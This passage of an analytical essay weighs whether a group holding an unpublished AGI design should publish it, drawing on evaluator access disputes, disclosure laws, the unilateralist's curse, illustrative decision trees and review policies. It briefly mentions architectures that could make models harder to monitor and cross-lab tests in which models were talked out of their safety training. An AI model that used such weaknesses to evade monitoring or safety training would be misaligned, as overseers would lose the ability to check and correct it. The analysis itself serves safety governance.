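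The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows these pressures in practice. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the non-profits changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had made some drafting and redaction decisions with the risk in mind that developers might not invite anyone in after the next serious incident if the report made outside investigations look not worthwhile for developers.

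No contract can fully remove this pressure, because a company that allows publication can still refuse to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Employees may feel the pressure too. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

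The argument about contracts reflects a real conflict. A source familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also show how risky a model is. For example, if recurrent depth made a model harder to monitor, an evaluator might have to name the architecture to explain why.

The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out when publication could cause harm. The company could correct errors and point out dangerous details. The public version would still have to include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement. This seems better than letting the company decide, since companies have trouble separating what would help a rival from what would embarrass them. However, one more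 person would know the secret, and somebody would have to choose and pay the reviewer.

### Governments and rival safety teams

Developers can show secrets to a government that has no wish to sell a competing product. AI companies have given government researchers access to their models, the filters that block dangerous requests, and training data, according to CyberScoop. This access helps the public only if the government has the expertise to judge what it sees and is willing to act on it or speak about it. Bostrom noted that openness about capabilities would also make it easier for a government to take over a leading project at the right moment. A designer who fears government control may therefore prefer to show officials less.

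Official reviews can be secret as well. The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models and to share the details only with participating companies, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government could publish a list of what it tests for without revealing anything about a company's design. Without that list, outsiders can't judge whether passing the review means much. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that this raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the leading models.

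Rivals' safety teams have more relevant expertise than almost anyone, but they are the people a company least wants to show its methods to. They can still test each other's systems from the outside. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's models, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well when users tried to talk them out of their safety training. The companies did not have to reveal their architectures or training methods, but they could not say why each other's models behaved as they did.

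Competitors also share information when they face a common threat. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to detect Chinese companies that trained on their models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies could also use the forum to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in models, although they have a more direct financial interest in stopping copies.

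### What the law requires

Three laws now cover disclosure by leading developers. None of them requires a company to publish its architecture or training method.

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to the authorities | What developers can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents for the most powerful models | The technical documentation, and trade secrets in the data summary |
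| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new leading model | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar safety information | Safety incidents | Trade secrets and security details |

The European Union goes furthest in requiring developers to disclose the design itself, but only to officials. Providers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the main design choices and the computing used, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. This lets someone outside the company compare its public claims with its actual methods, but it also creates another copy of the documents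 that a spy could steal.

Companies must publish a summary of their training data on an official form. It must name the largest sources, including the top 10% of the websites they copied, by amount of content. It doesn't have to give the exact mixture, which would be more useful to a rival. The Act also exempts developers from most of the documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

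Developers of the most powerful models can also sign a voluntary code, agreeing to send the AI Office detailed reports on each model's risks. They agree to publish summaries if needed to assess or reduce those risks, but can leave out sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

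California also limits how developers can use trade secrets to justify withholding information. A company that cuts something from a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the cut was honest, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before publication.

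The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York amended it to follow California's law closely, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

Staff can reveal what a company has hidden from these reports. The European and Californian laws protect whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets (Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*). This argument is weaker against confidential disclosures to a regulator than against public ones, because a whistleblower can go to a regulator without giving the design to a competitor.

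All three laws were written with large companies in mind. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. SB 53 applies to models above $10^{26}$, and its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million. DeepSeek-R1 falls below both compute thresholds. The EU can designate a model below its threshold if it judges the model powerful enough, but it has to know the model exists. A small group with an unusually efficient AGI design might therefore have no legal duty to tell anyone about it until after it had built and released the system.

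## How should the holder of an unpublished design decide?

A small group or lone researcher who believes they have worked out how to build AGI is probably wrong. MIRI's search for new foundations for AI largely failed, and most innovations in language models have helped only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 such beliefs is correct, and that a group can run a test that a working design passes 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. Passing the test raises the probability that the design works from 1% to about 8%. Passing a second, independent test of the same accuracy raises it to only 45%.

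The group can do the early tests alone. It should first write down what result would count as failure, then compare its design with a strong existing method using the same computing power. It should repeat the comparison at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but other advantages may shrink.

Outsiders can check a system's results without seeing its design. For example, a reviewer could write new problems and watch the system solve them on a computer with no internet connection, so nobody else's model can supply the answers. This would show that the system can solve those problems, but not that it would keep improving with more computing power.

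Somebody probably has to read the design to judge that. The best reader has trained large models, has no plans to build a competitor and is willing to tell the group it is wrong.

Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) includes a calculation for a company of 30 people. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. By the same arithmetic, the chance for three readers is 86%.

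A researcher who worries about losing credit can publish a cryptographic hash of the design, a short string of characters computed from the design file. The string doesn't reveal the design, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the file existed when the string was published.

### The unilateralist's curse

If the design passes these tests, the group has to consider that others may have found it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why well-meaning people in this position publish too often. Suppose that ten groups hold the same idea, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one group publishes is

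$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 65\%$$

Each group is right 90% of the time, but the idea still gets out about two times in three, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether this did more harm than good. A clearer example of harm is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859.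 Many other people could have done the same, but the harm required only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little damage.

The 65% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so they may all be wrong for the same reason. If every group always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 10%, however many groups there were. On the other hand, everyone in the model acts for the common good, whereas real groups can also gain money and reputation by publishing. The curse is strongest when many groups hold the idea, but that is also when one group's silence does least to keep it from careless developers.

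### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups first share their evidence and reasoning. This is difficult with an AGI design, because the groups may not know about one another and explaining the danger may mean revealing the idea.

A group that can't talk to the others can still adjust its judgement. Its decision changes the outcome only if no other group publishes, so it should estimate the value of publishing as if all the others had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, publishing an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and each group publishes only if its estimate of the value is above a threshold. The best threshold is zero for a group on its own, 0.54 standard deviations when there are two groups, and 1 standard deviation when there are four.

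The groups could also keep their own opinions but defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote when they act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than others, though few people would accept such a rule. If the groups can't hold a vote, each can imagine how the others would vote and act on the result. Scientists have agreed to hold back before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

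It is not obvious who should vote. A vote limited to groups able to publish the design leaves out researchers who stopped working on it because they thought it was dangerous, as well as everyone else the system might affect.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out how much caution can achieve without a vote. In one example, 15 groups must decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each group's judgement is 75% accurate. If the other 14 would publish whenever they thought the paper was good, their silence means that they all thought it was bad, so the last group should stay silent too. But if every group reasons this way, silence no longer reveals anyone's opinion, and each group should go back to trusting its own. The stable outcome is a compromise in which a group that favours publication publishes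 about 15% of the time. The post's formulas give the following error rates:

| How the 15 groups decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Being more cautious helps the holders of a design decide well, but voting together on whether to publish helps far more. A group that can't find the other holders can get some of this benefit by asking several independent reviewers and following the majority. If five reviewers are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

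### Does deference suppress useful work?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might have done harm in the past, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought he shouldn't, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. A vote that included the public might have favored publication. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage.

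*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, makes the objection more strongly. It argues that people already have many reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of losing money or promotion, so a further rule against acting alone would slow progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery.

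These examples are weaker than they look. The curse affects people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it, and Tubman had no reason to treat slave owners' opposition as honest advice. The colleagues who opposed Semmelweis did want patients to live, as he did, but a hospital could have stopped the handwashing if it had proved harmful. Nobody can withdraw a published AGI design, and the post itself says that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

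The objection is more convincing for research than for publication. A group that stops exploring an idea because others disapprove may never find out that the others were wrong. One commenter on the post sensibly advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A designer who follows this advice can keep working on an unpopular approach and testing it privately, but would need other people's agreement before publishing.

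### A decision tree

Reviewers need something more specific to vote on than a general feeling about openness. The decision tree below is of the kind Goertzel suggested, and it reduces his three risks to two kinds of developer. All its numbers are invented. "Failure" means that the first AGI does catastrophic harm.

| Choice | Who builds AGI first | Probability | Chance of failure | Contribution to risk |
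|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the design closed | A careful group | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Keep the design closed | A careless group | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Publish it | A careful group | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Publish it | A careless group | 40% | 40% | 16% |

The total risk is 13% if the design stays closed and 22% if the group publishes it. The difference comes from multiplying two gaps:

$$(0.9-0.6)\times(0.4-0.1)=0.09$$

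In this model, the risk added by publishing grows with how much it raises the chance that a careless group finishes first and with how much more dangerous careless groups are than careful ones. If either amount is zero, publishing adds no risk.

Openness may also make the systems safer, as Goertzel expected. To bring the risk back down to 13%, it would have to cut both failure rates by about 41%, to 5.9% for careful groups and 23.6% for careless ones. Even if outside criticism made careful groups' systems perfectly safe, careless groups would still contribute 16%, more than the whole risk of keeping the design closed. With these numbers, publication can be the safer choice only if careless developers also adopt the improvements.

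The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Risk if closed | Risk if published | Cut in failure rates needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 22% | 41% |
| Leaks or rediscovery reduce the careful group's chance of finishing first from 90% to 75% if the design is closed | 17.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Few careless groups can afford to use the design, so a careful group finishes first 80% of the time if it is published | 13% | 16% | 19% |
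| Careful groups fail 20% of the time | 22% | 28% | 21% |
| Careless groups fail 80% of the time | 17% | 38% | 55% |
| Secrecy raises careful groups' failure rate to 20%, but publication leaves it at 10% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

The last row shows that the case for keeping the design closed disappears if secrecy leaves the careful group with too few critics and this doubles its failure rate. Almost every group that fills in such a tree will count itself as careful, so someone outside the group should estimate that failure rate.

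The tree should also include private review. Suppose that showing the design to a few critics cuts the careful group's failure rate from 10% to 7%, but leaks reduce the group's chance of finishing first from 90% to 85%. The risk is then about 12%, slightly lower than with complete secrecy and much lower than with publication.

These figures assume that the design works. If it has only a 1% chance of working, publishing adds about 0.09 percentage points of risk instead of 9. The benefits that depend on a working design shrink by the same proportion, so the lower risk doesn't make publication the better choice. Criticism is useful even if the design is wrong, but the group can get much of it from private readers.

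The tree also leaves out timing, the benefits of AGI and differences between catastrophes. Its main use is to show where people disagree. For example, two reviewers may both expect publication to help careless groups but reach opposite conclusions because only one thinks those groups will copy the safeguards.

### Written procedures

A group can decide more fairly if it chooses its reviewers and rules before it has a result it wants to publish. Conjecture wrote its policy for a small company. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes recommendations for the whole field and comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. People on AI forums have also suggested less formal arrangements.

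| Procedure | Who reviews | Main test | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Project members, a coordinator and trusted outsiders | Whether the work could make AI more capable | Binding on the company's staff |
| Partnership on AI | Research leaders, then a separate panel at the journal or conference | Likely harm, with more scrutiny for bigger advances | Similar requirements at a major conference, which came first |
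| Forum proposals | A few trusted researchers or a government agency | Who could use the idea, and whether anyone can fix the danger | Informal suggestions only |

Conjecture classifies a new project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. A written list names everyone who knows about the project, and members share information by word of mouth where possible. An "infohazard coordinator", initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret. Project members can propose adding someone to the list, but the coordinator can veto the addition. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including senior managers.

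Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can be made public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Requiring every member to agree stops one reckless optimist from publishing, but it also lets one overcautious member block a harmless paper, a problem Bostrom and colleagues also describe. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper, at least one will block it 41% of the time. This may be acceptable for an AGI design, but it is a serious drawback for routine research.

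Conjecture's rules cover who decides in more detail than how to decide. Its examples of hazardous information include code and techniques that train models faster, and even the company's interest in a known technique. The rules include no method for weighing a safety benefit against a gain in capability, so the reviewers would still need something like the decision tree.

In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. They knew of only one that had done so privately. They did not say how many projects the policy had kept secret or whether any secrets had leaked, so there is little evidence of how well it worked.

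The Partnership on AI recommends reviewing possible harms when research begins, while researchers can still change their plans. It suggests that authors report how much computing they used, partly because this helps others estimate who could copy the work. It lists radical departures from common machine-learning architectures as a reason for extra scrutiny, a criterion that would cover many AGI designs. If a paper seems too risky to publish in full, a panel with varied expertise could recommend removing parts of it, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to approved people.

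The panel should not rely only on the authors' list of dangers, because authors who expect rejection have a reason to leave out the worst ones. The Partnership also warns that a review can create false confidence and that a detailed discussion of misuse can help malicious readers. Conference review comes too late for the holder of an AGI design, since submitting the paper shows the design to strangers. The Partnership suggested exploring an advisory body for AI like the American biosecurity board. Such a body could help people who have no trusted reviewers.

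Forum users have proposed simpler rules. One, based on a deadline used in computer security, is to tell a government agency about the design and publish it 90 days later, but some developers would still be careless after that wait. A more useful suggestion is to review an idea more strictly if a university group could use it to improve a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars than if it would need a company's largest computers.

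### The value of waiting

A group can publish a withheld design at any time but can't undo publication, so waiting has some value even when publishing and withholding look about equally risky.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group doesn't know how much openness would improve safety. There is a 50% chance that it would cut both failure rates by 60%, which would reduce the risk of publishing from 22% to 8.8%, and a 50% chance that it would make no difference. Publishing immediately carries an average risk of 15.4%, compared with 13% for keeping the design closed. If the group can find out which case is true before it decides, it publishes only in the first, and its average risk falls to

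$$\frac{8.8\%+13\%}{2}=10.9\%$$

Waiting helps only if the group uses the time to learn something, for instance by having private reviewers look for faults or checking whether careless developers adopt published safeguards. It also has irreversible downsides, because outside safety researchers lose time they could have spent studying the design, and a careless group may rediscover it and build the system first. The group should therefore set a date for its next review and agree on events that would bring it forward, such as a leak or signs that a rival has found the same method.
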